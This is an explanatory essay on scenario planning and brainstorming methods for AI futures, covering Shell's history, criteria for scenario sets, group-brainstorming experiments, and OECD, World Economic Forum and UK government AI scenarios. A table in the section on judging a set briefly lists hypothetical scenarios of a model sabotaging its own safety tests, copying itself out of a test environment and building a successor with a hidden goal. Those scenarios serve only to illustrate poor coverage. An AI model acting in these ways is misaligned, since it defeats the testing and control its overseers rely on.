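# Scenario planning and structured brainstorming for widening the range of AI futures considered

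## What scenarios are for and how a set of them is judged

Scenario planning is a family of methods for making decisions when the future is hard to predict. Planners write several descriptions of how events might unfold and ask how a policy or an investment would fare in each. The French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, took it up in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s, according to Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*. People who work on AI policy now use it too, and like earlier planners, they can prepare only for futures they have thought of.

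### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a description of a course of events leading to a possible future, with no claim that it is the likely one. The idea comes from the American strategist Herman Kahn, whose *The Use of Scenarios* (1967) describes a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to the situation under study.

Scholars have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what "scenario" means. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) counted the words in 77 definitions from the literature and found a good deal of agreement: a scenario is a possible and internally consistent story about the future, shaped by forces outside its users' control. It also belongs to a scenario set, the group of meaningfully different alternatives that an exercise produces and uses together.

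A forecast, unlike a scenario, is a claim about what will happen or how probable it is. In everyday use, a prediction is a forecast of one definite outcome. "There is a 30 percent chance that AI systems will do most paid programming by 2030" is a forecast, and one can score a forecaster who has made enough such statements. Nobody can score a scenario this way, because its author never said that the events would happen. Not having to make that claim is useful, but it also makes bad scenario work hard to detect.

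Scenario planning also differs from sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst keeps one model of the world, changes an input and sees how far the result moves. Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at Shell, thought that most so-called scenarios were little more than this. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) gave the example of planners who assume an oil price of $20 or $40 a barrel and work out the consequences of each. He considered the exercise useless to managers because it did not change their assumptions about who sets the price and why.

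### Why AI planners use scenarios

Good forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, points out that many questions about catastrophic risk from AI have no similar cases to draw on. It also cites a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in which forecasts on AI questions narrowly beat chance, though another analysis of a different set of AI questions found a better record. In a later tournament, forecasters with strong track records and subject experts debated for months, but their estimates of extinction risk from AI did not converge.

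These results give reasons to distrust numbers about AI, but they don't by themselves justify trusting scenarios. The better argument for scenarios concerns the list of outcomes that the numbers are assigned to.

Suppose a planner lists three ways in which advanced AI might turn out and gives them probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. These add up to 100, which leaves no room for a fourth outcome. If the outcomes missing from the list deserve 40 percent between them, the three figures should be 30, 18 and 12. Adding a line for "something else" would fix the arithmetic, but it is too vague to plan for. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025) distinguishes between risk, where people know the probabilities, uncertainty, where they can assess the outcomes but not the probabilities, and ambiguity, where they do not understand the problem well. Much long-range planning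 for AI falls under ambiguity, where the first job is to improve the list of outcomes.

Convergence Analysis concedes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners must eventually judge which group of scenarios is more likely. It argues that scenarios complement forecasts by helping people find the right questions to forecast.

Planners usually build scenarios from a handful of critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly to the outcome but whose course is unknown, such as the pace of AI progress or the difficulty of making AI systems safe. Wack insisted on separating these from predetermined elements, his term for events that have already occurred but whose consequences have not yet arrived. For example, when heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people downstream can be sure of high water within days. Every scenario for those days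 should include the flood, and the scenarios should differ in what is still uncertain.

### Kahn, Osborn and the Shell story

The methods have two separate origins. One is brainstorming, which the advertising executive Alex Osborn popularised in the 1940s and 1950s as a way for groups to produce many ideas by postponing criticism. Osborn wanted ideas for products and campaigns, and his technique did not include a way to combine them into a description of a possible future.

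At RAND, Kahn worked through how a nuclear war might begin, spread and end, and he borrowed the word "scenario" from the film business. Spaniol and Rowland say the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it to him because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough. In 1967 Kahn led an exercise on the year 2000 at the Hudson Institute. According to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, Wack and his colleague Ted Newland took part.

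Wack was a former magazine editor. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell brought him in to win the attention of its most senior executives, which took him several attempts. His team's first full set, from 1971, had four scenarios: one without surprises, one with much higher taxes on oil production, one with low growth and one in which coal and nuclear power displaced oil. In September 1972 the team presented six more in two families. The first family included a disruption of the oil supply in 1975. The planners wrote the second, which had no disruption, largely to show managers how much luck a smooth future would require. The oil embargo came in October 1973, two years earlier than the planners' date.

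Other companies followed, and Phadnis (2017) reports that by 1981, 38 percent of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies, said they used scenario planning.

Shell (2013) describes the story as a success, with decision makers "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". But Wack wrote that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on what they had heard. Schoemaker and Phadnis say the company ignored its first scenarios because a small group of planners in London had written them without involving enough senior leaders.

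Another reason for caution is that Wack's team foresaw the disruption by studying the exporting countries one by one, not by imagining widely. It found that none had both large reserves and the capacity to spend the revenue from pumping them quickly, so none had a motive to supply all the oil that consumers were expected to want. By 1973 the planners considered the disruption certain, though not its date or size, and built it into their main scenarios. Those scenarios were close to a good forecast written as a story. *Ghost in a Shell* mentions that a study at BP, a rival company, also predicted a supply constraint caused by the oil-exporting countries.

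One success does not show that a method works. A test would compare organisations that used scenarios with similar ones that did not, and it would count failures as well as successes. Shell's planners failed to anticipate the fall of the Berlin Wall, and strategy+business lists costly failed investments in the 1970s and 1980s, as well as the 1995 plan to sink the Brent Spar oil storage facility at sea, among the mistakes that scenarios might have helped Shell to avoid. Like the embargo, these are anecdotes, and they do not settle whether scenarios work. The embargo case shows only that planners described a major disruption before it happened, and that describing it was not enough to make most of the company act.

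### Judging one scenario

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) collects from the literature four criteria that planners commonly use to judge a scenario. One example of a scenario is a government seizing control of its country's leading AI company.

A scenario must be plausible, meaning that it could happen, but it need not be likely. It must also be internally consistent. If the government in the story has shut down every large data centre, the company cannot go on training ever larger models in them. A scenario should also be relevant to its reader's decisions. The seizure bears directly on those of a defence ministry and hardly at all on those of a school board. Finally, a scenario should be challenging, in that it contradicts what its audience expects.

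It is hard for a scenario to be both plausible and challenging, because people tend to find plausible what they already expect. Chermack and colleagues summarise a case from NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a planning team wrote scenarios that included a growing role for commercial spaceflight. The centre's leaders rejected the scenarios at a retreat in 2006, and many of the leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. Fourteen years later, a private company carried astronauts to the International Space Station.

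The four criteria are conventions of scenario planning, and other lists exist. *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility* (Dhami, Wicke and Önkal), which examined a technique that intelligence analysts use, included completeness among its five criteria. Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) observe that little research exists on how to ensure the quality of scenarios or classify them by it.

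### Judging a set

A fifth criterion applies only to the set as a whole. Abdelwahed and colleagues say that its scenarios should differ in structure rather than be variations on one base case. Structural differences matter because they affect coverage, the share of the relevant possibilities that a scenario set or list of ideas represents.

Imagine a team that cares about three critical uncertainties. AI progress may be slow or fast. A few companies, a government or a great many actors may control the leading systems. Safety methods may hold or fail. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. The team writes these five scenarios:

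| Scenario | Progress | Control | Safety methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model sabotages its own safety tests | Fast | A few companies | Fail |
| A model copies itself out of a test environment | Fast | A few companies | Fail |
| A company hides alarming test results in order to launch first | Fast | A few companies | Fail |
| Automated researchers build a successor with a hidden goal | Fast | A few companies | Fail |
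| A company discovers a hidden goal in time and retrains the model | Fast | A few companies | Hold |

Each of the five scenarios could be plausible, consistent, relevant and challenging, but together they cover only two of the twelve combinations, or 17 percent. A reader who prepared for all five would have no plan for slow progress, a government project or powerful systems available to everyone. Five scenarios from five different combinations would have covered 42 percent with the same amount of writing.

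Scenarios can differ widely from each other and still leave most of the range uncovered. Two scenarios from opposite corners of the grid, with every factor reversed, differ as much as any pair can, but they too cover only two of the twelve.

The percentages count every combination equally, although some matter far more than others and a few may be impossible. They also depend on which uncertainties the grid includes. If a colleague points out that a war might interrupt the supply of chips, adding that uncertainty doubles the number of combinations to 24, and the coverage of the better set drops from 42 to 21 percent even though its scenarios have not changed. A team that calculates its own coverage will tend to overestimate it, because the count leaves out uncertainties that nobody has raised.

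A set of scenarios can cover a wide range of futures and still not be useful. Wack thought that his 1971 scenarios for Shell covered a wide range and that each was consistent, but the company's top managers could not use them.

### Where possibilities drop out

Planners usually build and use a set of scenarios in six steps. They collect ideas, combine them, discard the inconsistent combinations, choose a few of the rest, develop those into stories or games, and use the result in a decision.

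Possibilities are lost at the collecting step when nobody mentions them, perhaps because everyone in the room has read the same books. They are lost at the combining step when there are too many to handle. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Hua and Belfield of EU competition law under different AI futures, in which five factors gave 486 combinations. They sensibly assessed the factors mostly one at a time, but this approach can miss effects that appear only when two factors occur together.

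Filtering removes contradictory futures, along with any that only look contradictory to the people doing the filtering. Choosing which of the remaining futures to use as scenarios narrows the set far more. In *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Paradice, who argued early for scenario methods in AI research, put the usual number of scenarios at two to eight. In another study that Convergence Analysis reviews, Kilian and colleagues went from about 15 million possible combinations to four scenarios.

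Writing a scenario out in detail narrows the set again. Many sequences of events can lead to the same end state, as Abdelwahed and colleagues note, but a detailed scenario describes only one of them. For example, a government might take control of an AI company after an accident, during a war or at the company's own request, and each route would give other people different warnings and different chances to respond.

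Scenarios can still fail at the last step, when they reach the people who are supposed to act on them. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a water utility in a large American city whose planners wrote varied scenarios of supply and demand. Most operational managers did not know what to do with them, and when someone proposed a new exercise ten years later, few wanted to take part. Schoemaker and Phadnis also advise organisations to watch for events that fit none of their scenarios, since these suggest that the set needs revision.

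## Collecting ideas from individuals and groups

Decades of experiments suggest that people produce more ideas when they work separately and then pool their lists than when they talk together, so the meeting that planners usually call is probably a poor way to start. However, people working alone still leave out a lot that they know.

### What one person leaves out

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested how well people can list what they want from a decision. MBA students wrote down every objective that mattered to them in choosing a business school. They then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of 28, and marked which of those matched something they had already written. The 62 students who completed the task correctly ticked 13.6 objectives on average, but had written only 6.0 of these themselves.

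Many of the missing objectives were important. Of these students, 71 percent had missed at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest. In a second study, 70 executive MBA students ranked the objectives about a week after writing their own, when they were less likely to remember which ones were theirs. Of this group, 79 percent had missed one of their top five, and 35 percent had missed their most important one.

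More time did not solve the problem. In a third study, 28 students looking for a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through. On average, they still wrote only 6.8 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. They rated the missed objectives an average of 6.8 on a nine-point scale of importance, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had written.

The high importance ratings suggest that people did not tick too many boxes when they saw the list, which would have exaggerated how much they had missed. Some students matched their own entries to the master list very generously, which had the opposite effect of making their lists look more complete than they were.

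Keeney saw the same thing at Seagate Software, where in 1995 he began interviewing 12 executives, for about an hour each, about what they wanted the new firm to achieve. He prompted them with categories such as customers and shareholders, and afterwards he let them correct their lists. Together they named 39 specific objectives, but the average executive named 14, or 36 percent, and only one named more than half. The 39 include only objectives that somebody mentioned, so the average executive's true share may have been lower.

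Objectives should be easier to list than futures, because people know best what they want. Planners also have no complete list of AI futures to check their own against, although they can estimate how much is missing.

In a later paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked students who had just done a similar task why they had missed so many objectives. About half said they had concentrated on too few aspects of the decision, and about a third said they had not thought hard enough. The data from the business school study fit the first explanation. When the researchers sorted each student's objectives into four categories, the students had listed far more than chance would predict in their best category and less than half as many as chance would predict in their worst. A planner who thinks of AI mainly as a security problem may likewise produce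 a long list with almost nothing in it about jobs or schools.

### Talking groups and separate individuals

If each person thinks of only some of the possibilities, combining several people's lists should cover more of them, and most people assume that this requires a meeting. Osborn gave brainstorming meetings four rules: produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, improve and combine others' suggestions, and criticise nothing. He claimed that the average person who follows these rules can think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

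A fair test of group brainstorming compares a group with the same number of people working separately. Researchers call the separate people a nominal group and pool their lists, counting duplicates once. According to *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987), Taylor, Berry and Block ran the first such test in 1958, with groups of four and 12-minute sessions. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups that talked, which was close to the reverse of what Osborn had claimed.

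Diehl and Stroebe listed 22 experiments of this kind. Nominal groups did better in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference. Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, combined the results of earlier research and found that talking groups lost quality as well as quantity. The loss was greater in larger groups, and greater when people spoke their ideas into a tape recorder than when they wrote them down. The result is reliable enough to use in teaching. Miller (2009) describes a classroom exercise in which nominal groups had a sizeable advantage across 105 groups of students.

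Researchers have offered three main explanations. One is free riding, in which people make less effort because nobody can tell who contributed what. Another is fear of evaluation, in which people withhold ideas that others might think foolish, even when the rules forbid criticism. The last is production blocking, in which people have to wait their turn because only one person can speak at a time.

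Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to separate these explanations. To test free riding, they told some teenage participants to expect a comparison of each person's output, and others to expect an assessment of only the total for four people. Individual assessment raised output, but even when everyone expected it, nominal groups still produced 84 ideas on average and talking groups only 32.

They then tested whether fear of evaluation explained why talking groups produced fewer ideas than nominal groups. Students working alone produced about 47 ideas per topic in normal conditions, but only about 26 when they believed that judges were listening or that psychology classes would watch a recording, so fear of evaluation does reduce output. If it also explained the gap, the threat of outside evaluation should have reduced the output of people working alone more than that of groups, whose members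 would already fear being evaluated by each other. A further experiment found no reliable difference of this kind, and nominal groups again produced about twice as many ideas as talking groups.

Diehl and Stroebe added production blocking to solitary work because nobody can remove it from a normal conversation. They put people in separate rooms to suggest ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Each room had a microphone and lights that showed who was speaking. Some participants could speak only when all the lights were off, while others could ignore the lights.

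| Set-up | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Talking together in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, hearing the others | 38 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, hearing nobody | 46 |
| Separate rooms, speaking at any time, hearing nobody | 103 |
| Working alone without lights | 106 |

Having to wait to speak cut the number of ideas by more than half, whether or not people could hear each other. The ordinary groups had time for more ideas, since talk filled only 73 percent of their session. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can keep only a few ideas in mind while they wait, and that the delay stops them from developing new ones. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* (2010), a review of three decades of this research, also concludes that waiting to speak interferes with thinking.

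Each row of the table is based on only three groups of four, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the difference between waiting and not waiting is large, and other work supports it. *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking* (1992), a thesis that studied 171 students in groups of three, found that groups with less blocking produced more ideas. Evaluation by outsiders had no significant effect.

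Fear of evaluation may still be a bigger problem in a ministry than among students, since an official whose superior is in the room has more to lose. Diehl and Stroebe describe an earlier experiment in which people produced the fewest ideas when they believed everyone else in the group had brainstormed before. These people also reported feeling more inhibited, although Diehl and Stroebe think they may simply have felt their own ideas weren't needed. Either reaction would be a problem for a panel of AI experts.

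### How other people's ideas narrow or widen a list

Most of these experiments counted ideas, but a long list can still have poor coverage. *Improving the Creativity of Organizational Work Groups* (Thompson, 2003) uses three measures from the psychologist J. P. Guilford. Fluency is the number of different ideas, flexibility is the number of different kinds of idea, and originality is how unusual the ideas are. A team that thinks of thirty ways for a model to escape from a laboratory has high fluency but low flexibility.

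Of the three measures, flexibility is the closest to coverage, but most of the evidence for nominal groups concerns the other two. *Productivity is not enough* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006) found that nominal groups produced more ideas, and more original ones, than interacting groups. Diehl and Stroebe found no difference in average quality, but groups with more ideas generally had more good ones.

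Groups also risk fixation, the narrowing of a person's ideas toward examples they have already seen or heard. In their second paper, Bond and colleagues tested this with 158 MBA students, who listed their objectives for choosing a school. Some started with a blank page, while others were given four examples, supposedly to help them get started. The students given examples missed an average of 10.8 objectives that they later recognised as their own, compared with 7.9 for those who started with a blank page.

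All four examples were about reputation, ranking or teaching quality, which may have kept students from thinking about cost or location. The experiment did not test whether more varied examples would do less harm, and the examples were printed rather than spoken by colleagues. Still, the result gives facilitators a good reason not to open a session on AI futures by describing a famous scenario.

In a review of the research in *Group Creativity*, Rietzschel and Nijstad (2020) conclude that when people don't have to wait for a turn, reading others' ideas can lead them to ideas they probably would not have had otherwise. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* adds that people have more original ideas when they explore a category deeply. Deep exploration is useful for inventing products, but it can reduce coverage, because an hour spent on one category leaves less time for the others.

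The two findings are compatible. A colleague's remark about cyberattacks may help someone think of an unusual cyberattack but also distract her from the point about pensions she was about to make. If she has already written that point down, she won't lose it by listening, so people should write first and exchange ideas afterwards.

### A session on AI to 2035

Suppose six ministry officials want to list the drivers of AI's course to 2035, meaning the factors that will shape it. They will later pick their critical uncertainties from this list.

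The participants start by writing silently for fifteen minutes. Each lists about seven drivers, and the facilitator removes duplicates, leaving twenty. These include better algorithms, chip supply, investment, regulation and rivalry between the United States and China. Because the participants write separately and then pool their ideas, they are a nominal group in the experimenters' sense, so the evidence that such groups produce more ideas than conversation applies directly.

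The wording a facilitator uses to ask people for more ideas makes a large difference. Bond and colleagues tested six ways of asking 295 MBA students to extend their lists of objectives for a summer internship. The students' initial lists averaged 6.4 entries.

| Request | Average number added |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.6 |
| Most people miss over half of their objectives, so think more deeply and add any others | 2.8 |
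| The same warning, and add at least three | 3.1 |
| The same warning, and add at least six | 3.9 |
| The same warning, and add at least nine | 4.9 |
| The same warning, with four categories to consider | 3.6 |

A polite request to check the list had almost no effect, and 80 percent of the students who received it added nothing. The warning produced most of the improvement, and a higher target helped further. Overall, the students considered their additions as important as their first entries. Bond and colleagues recommend asking people to double their lists, so the facilitator tells the officials that they have probably missed half of what they know and asks each for seven more entries. One official adds electricity supply, and another adds whether insurers will cover damage caused by AI systems.

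She then gives them headings: technology, money, governments, the public, physical resources and "other". The evidence for such category prompts is mixed. Twenty doctoral students thinking about dissertation topics listed an average of 7.25 objectives and added 4.5 more when they received headings, but they also had a second chance to think, which may explain some of the increase. MBA students who had headings from the start wrote 12.7 objectives, compared with 9.2 for students without headings. Their lists were more detailed but missed just as many items on the master list. In the test of six requests, headings had no reliable advantage over the warning alone.

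Headings help a team see where its list is empty. The officials have nothing under "the public", so they add local opposition to data centres and a loss of trust after a scandal. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of methods from other industries, strongly recommends ready-made classifications of risk, partly because they can be used as input to other techniques. But a classification may discourage people from considering risks outside it, so it is safer to introduce one after people have made their own lists.

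The officials can now share their ideas, for example by using the nominal group technique, which the management researchers Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed around 1970. The name is confusing because people who use the technique meet, unlike the members of a nominal group in an experiment. Participants first write silently, then take turns reading out one idea each until nobody has any left. They discuss the ideas to clarify them, then vote in private.

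Bond and colleagues recommend a similar procedure, without the vote, but they did not test it on groups. Diehl and Stroebe mention a 1972 result from Bouchard, in which groups produced more ideas when members had to contribute in a fixed order and say "pass" if they had nothing. In the ministry, reading aloud shows that two officials who both wrote "regulation" meant different things. One meant licences for large models and the other meant who pays when a system causes harm, so the facilitator lists two separate drivers.

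Brainwriting avoids taking turns. Everyone writes ideas on a sheet, passes it on, then reads and adds to the sheet they receive. Electronic brainstorming does the same with keyboards and a shared screen. Rietzschel and Nijstad report that both methods remove the loss that talking groups suffer, and that some evidence suggests they also stimulate ideas. In an earlier review, Stroebe and Diehl found that even the most successful methods had only brought group members up to the level they would have reached alone. It is therefore safer to expect these methods to prevent the harm of waiting to speak than to expect them to beat working separately.

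In the ministry, the officials pass around the sheet that begins with "supply of chips". The next official adds that an export ban might push a country to build its own chip industry, and another that the world might then have two incompatible sets of AI systems. The facilitator could also circulate a language model's suggestions at this stage, when they can no longer influence the first lists.

The remaining two methods give people a different starting point. In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, people assume a plan has already failed and write down why. The facilitator says it is 2035 and the ministry's AI strategy has been a disaster. One official writes that the few colleagues who understood the technology left for better-paid jobs. Another writes that the strategy depended on a single foreign supplier, which cut off access during a trade dispute. The group had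 not listed either risk before.

Koessler and Schuett describe a related technique, the fishbone method, in which people draw a diagram from a risk back to its sources by repeatedly asking why or how it might occur. Both techniques work backwards from a bad outcome, so they will miss what leads to good ones unless the team also imagines a success and explains how it came about.

None of the experiments described above tested the premortem, but there is indirect reason to expect it to help. Telling people that their lists were incomplete led them to add about five times as much, and a premortem similarly makes it hard to assume that everything is in order. This analogy is no basis for estimating how many ideas, or kinds of idea, a premortem would add.

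The futures wheel, which the futurist Jerome Glenn devised in the early 1970s, works in the other direction. A team writes an event in the middle of a sheet, its direct consequences in a ring around it, the consequences of those in a second ring, and so on. The officials start with AI systems doing most paid programming. A direct consequence is that companies hire few junior programmers. As a result, few people in the 2030s have enough experience to check AI-written code, so governments have to take companies' word that their systems are safe. The officials had listed regulation as a driver but had not mentioned the supply of people able to enforce it.

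The experiments above did not cover the futures wheel either. Its obvious weakness is that people must already have thought of the event in the middle, so the method extends a list more easily than it corrects one. Each step is also a guess. If each of the three steps in the example has an even chance of following from the one before, the whole chain is about 12 percent likely, but the result can still go on a list of possibilities.

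Officials should be careful about ending a brainstorming session with a vote. Rietzschel and Nijstad report that groups are bad at picking out their most creative ideas. In several studies, the ideas groups selected were no better than the average of all the ideas they had produced, and groups seemed to prefer feasible ideas to original ones. A team that wants to cover a wide range of futures should keep the full list and choose from it later.

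Group meetings are still useful. Rietzschel and Nijstad note that organisations also use them to learn who knows what and to build teams. Planners have another reason to meet, because managers may ignore scenarios they did not help to write, as managers at Shell did. Whom to invite depends on what diverse groups add.

### The OECD's list of 131 items

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collected ideas about AI on a larger scale in 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and the German official Michael Schönstein chaired its expert group on AI futures. OECD staff drafted a list of items from their own research and earlier discussions. The experts then commented on it in their own time, which the OECD called an asynchronous brainstorming and validation exercise. The final list had 131 items: 43 potential risks, 21 potential benefits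 and 67 potential solutions.

The experts did not have to wait for a turn to speak, which was an advantage. But they were responding to a draft, much like the students who found examples at the top of the page. The OECD did not compare the result with lists that the experts had written from scratch, so nobody knows how much the draft narrowed their thinking. The total also overstates how many futures the list describes, because it includes solutions, which are things that governments might do. The other 64 items are about what AI might bring, and two thirds of them are risks.

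The experts then gave every item two ratings from 0 to 10, one for how important it was for governments to focus on it and one for how much a group of like-minded countries could do about it. The OECD also calculated how much the experts disagreed on each item, to find subjects worth debating.

Some members of the group said that people are biased towards things they know, which might explain the high scores in the first results for some items on AI safety and for risks in general. Members also pointed out that the survey had concentrated on the impact of AI and paid less attention to the speed of its development. This was a large gap in a list of 131 items, because speed affects how well people can respond and is one of the most common critical uncertainties in AI scenarios.

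To prepare for scenarios, the staff took the most important fifth of the items and kept those that were also in the top half for how much governments could do about them. This makes sense for choosing policies, but it is risky for scenarios because it removes important developments that governments cannot easily influence, which may be the ones they most need to prepare for. The staff drew twelve short descriptions from the remaining items, six of desirable futures and six of undesirable ones. Several were opposites, such as AI's benefits spreading widely and AI's benefits going to a select few. A pair like this describes two possible outcomes of one uncertainty, which planners still have to combine with other uncertainties to build a scenario.

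## Combining uncertainties into scenarios

The simplest way to build scenarios is to take a single uncertainty, mark a few points along its range and describe the world at each point. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, does this with the pace of AI progress. In the first scenario, progress stalls and AI in 2030 can do roughly what it could do in 2025. In the second, progress slows, and AI handles well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. In the third, it continues at its recent speed, and AI can do many professional tasks that take a person a month. In the fourth, it accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people in most or all abilities.

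The team reviewed research, consulted experts and extrapolated trends, and concluded that the evidence ruled out none of the four scenarios. It did not assign probabilities to them.

Four scenarios on a line from stalling to accelerating progress are easy to remember and cover most of the possibilities for how fast AI advances. But they leave out who controls AI, whether it is safe and who loses work because of it. A single line also makes it easy to assume that all of AI's abilities improve together. Hobbs and colleagues, who scored AI on nine abilities from language to robotics, therefore added two variants to each scenario. Some of these, such as "Digital Only AI" and "Forgetful AI", describe systems that are much better at some things than at others.

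### Crossing two uncertainties

The best-known way to combine uncertainties uses two of them. Suppose the ministry officials give each driver on their list two ratings from 1 to 5, one for its importance to their strategy and one for how uncertain its course is. An ageing workforce gets 4 for importance but 1 for uncertainty, so it belongs in every scenario as one of Wack's predetermined elements. The pace of AI progress and public trust in AI score highest on both ratings, so the officials choose them as axes. They describe two extremes for each, cross them to make four cells, and write a story for each cell.

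The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) has two axes, the pace of AI progress and how well prepared workers are for it.

| | Most workers are ready | Few workers are ready |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential AI progress | Supercharged Progress | The Age of Displacement |
| Incremental AI progress | Co-Pilot Economy | Stalled Progress |

In Supercharged Progress, many jobs disappear, but workers move into new ones, often directing groups of AI agents. In the Age of Displacement, companies automate faster than people can retrain, and unemployment rises sharply. In the Co-Pilot Economy, AI mostly helps people do their existing jobs. In Stalled Progress, companies that cannot find skilled staff automate what they can, and a few firms and regions get most of the benefit.

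The method works well only if the two uncertainties are largely independent. Suppose each has two equally likely outcomes. If they are independent, each of the four combinations has a 25 percent chance. If the outcomes go together 90 percent of the time, two combinations have a 45 percent chance each and the other two only 5 percent each. A scenario does not have to be likely, but a team with only four can't easily justify using two of them on outcomes with a combined 10 percent chance.

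The Forum's axes may have this problem, because workers have less time to prepare when AI improves faster. For the scenario that combines exponential progress with ready workers, the Forum had to assume a radical redesign of education and training within about five years.

The method's other defect is less obvious. With only four cells, a third uncertainty cannot vary separately, so the writers must give it a single value in each story. For example, the Forum's scenarios differ in who controls the AI industry. In Supercharged Progress, competition from open-source models keeps AI cheap. In the Age of Displacement, a handful of companies with state-like power control the leading models, the computing power and the data. Both scenarios have exponential progress, and on the axes they differ only in how well prepared workers are. It is hard to see why a badly trained workforce would concentrate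 the AI industry. None of the four scenarios combines fast progress, well-prepared workers and a few dominant companies.

If control of the industry has two possible outcomes, the three uncertainties make eight combinations, and four scenarios cover at most half of them. With five uncertainties of two outcomes each, four scenarios cover at most an eighth of the combinations. The Forum lists nine strategies it calls "no-regret" because they should help businesses in any scenario, but a business could still regret them in a combination that the chart leaves out.

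### What a two-by-two chart can show

Crossing two axes can still show people a possibility they have overlooked. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, use a two-by-two chart to explain the purpose of STABL, their new research organisation. The chart plots how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society (vertical axis) against how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and organisational inertia (horizontal axis).

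People who expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks are at the top left. Kapoor and colleagues put many heads of AI companies there, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing AI's progress as the main way to keep society safe. People who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to adapt to them are at the bottom right.

On a single scale from enthusiasm to resistance, someone who agreed with parts of both views would look like a moderate. The second axis puts people who take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously in a separate quadrant at the top right. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves there and argue that too little work comes from it.

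Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where some people predict that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept the reply but also ask how drug testing could become faster, which neither side pays much attention to.

The chart's axes measure people's attitudes, so its quadrants contain groups of people rather than future scenarios. Each axis also has an obviously better end, since few people would admit to not taking something important seriously, so the top right quadrant was bound to look attractive. When presenting the chart, Kapoor and colleagues describe three quadrants and leave out the people who take neither AI nor the bottlenecks seriously.

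A planner could turn the chart into scenarios by replacing each attitude with what it is about. One axis would then be how capable AI becomes, and the other how strongly institutions slow its effects. This also clarifies the disagreement. People at the top left think sufficiently capable AI would overcome the bottlenecks, so they see the two uncertainties as correlated and the combination of very capable AI and strong bottlenecks as very unlikely. Kapoor and colleagues expect roughly that combination.

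### Morphological analysis

Planners who want to combine more than two uncertainties can use morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s. They list the possible states of each uncertainty, form every combination and remove the inconsistent ones.

The UK Government Office for Science used this method, together with expert workshops, for its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). It did the work quickly in 2023 to inform that year's AI Safety Summit. With help from more than 70 experts, the team identified 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation.

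The team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030 for each of the five uncertainties. At the lower end of capability, AI improves gradually and answers requests under human supervision. At the upper end, it can improve itself, set its own goals and act in the physical world without human input. With two outcomes each, the five uncertainties make 32 combinations.

The team then ran a consistency check, judging whether each outcome of one uncertainty could hold together with each outcome of the others. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, so a full check takes 40 judgements.

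Checking pairs is efficient because each rejected pair eliminates several scenarios at once. Suppose a team decides that self-improving AI could not exist in a world that hardly uses AI. The team can then cross out all eight combinations that contain both, whatever happens to access, safety and cooperation.

The British team's check removed 19 of the 32 combinations, leaving 13. Experts voted on these to help choose five that were diverse and interesting enough to develop. The team then replaced the simple extremes with scores from 1 to 5, where 5 means the most capable, accessible, safe, used or cooperative.

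| Uncertainty | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The scenarios in the table are more varied than four cells would allow. Two of them have the most capable AI, for example, but in one it is open to everyone and in the other a few companies control it.

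However, the cooperation scores never rise above 3. The Government Office for Science deliberately left out largely favourable futures. It wanted officials to test policies against the scenarios, so it assumed no new action by the UK government, and most of the experts thought a good outcome would require such action. Leaving out these futures makes sense for finding weaknesses in a policy, but it means officials cannot use the scenarios to find out whether a policy would waste an opportunity if countries cooperated closely.

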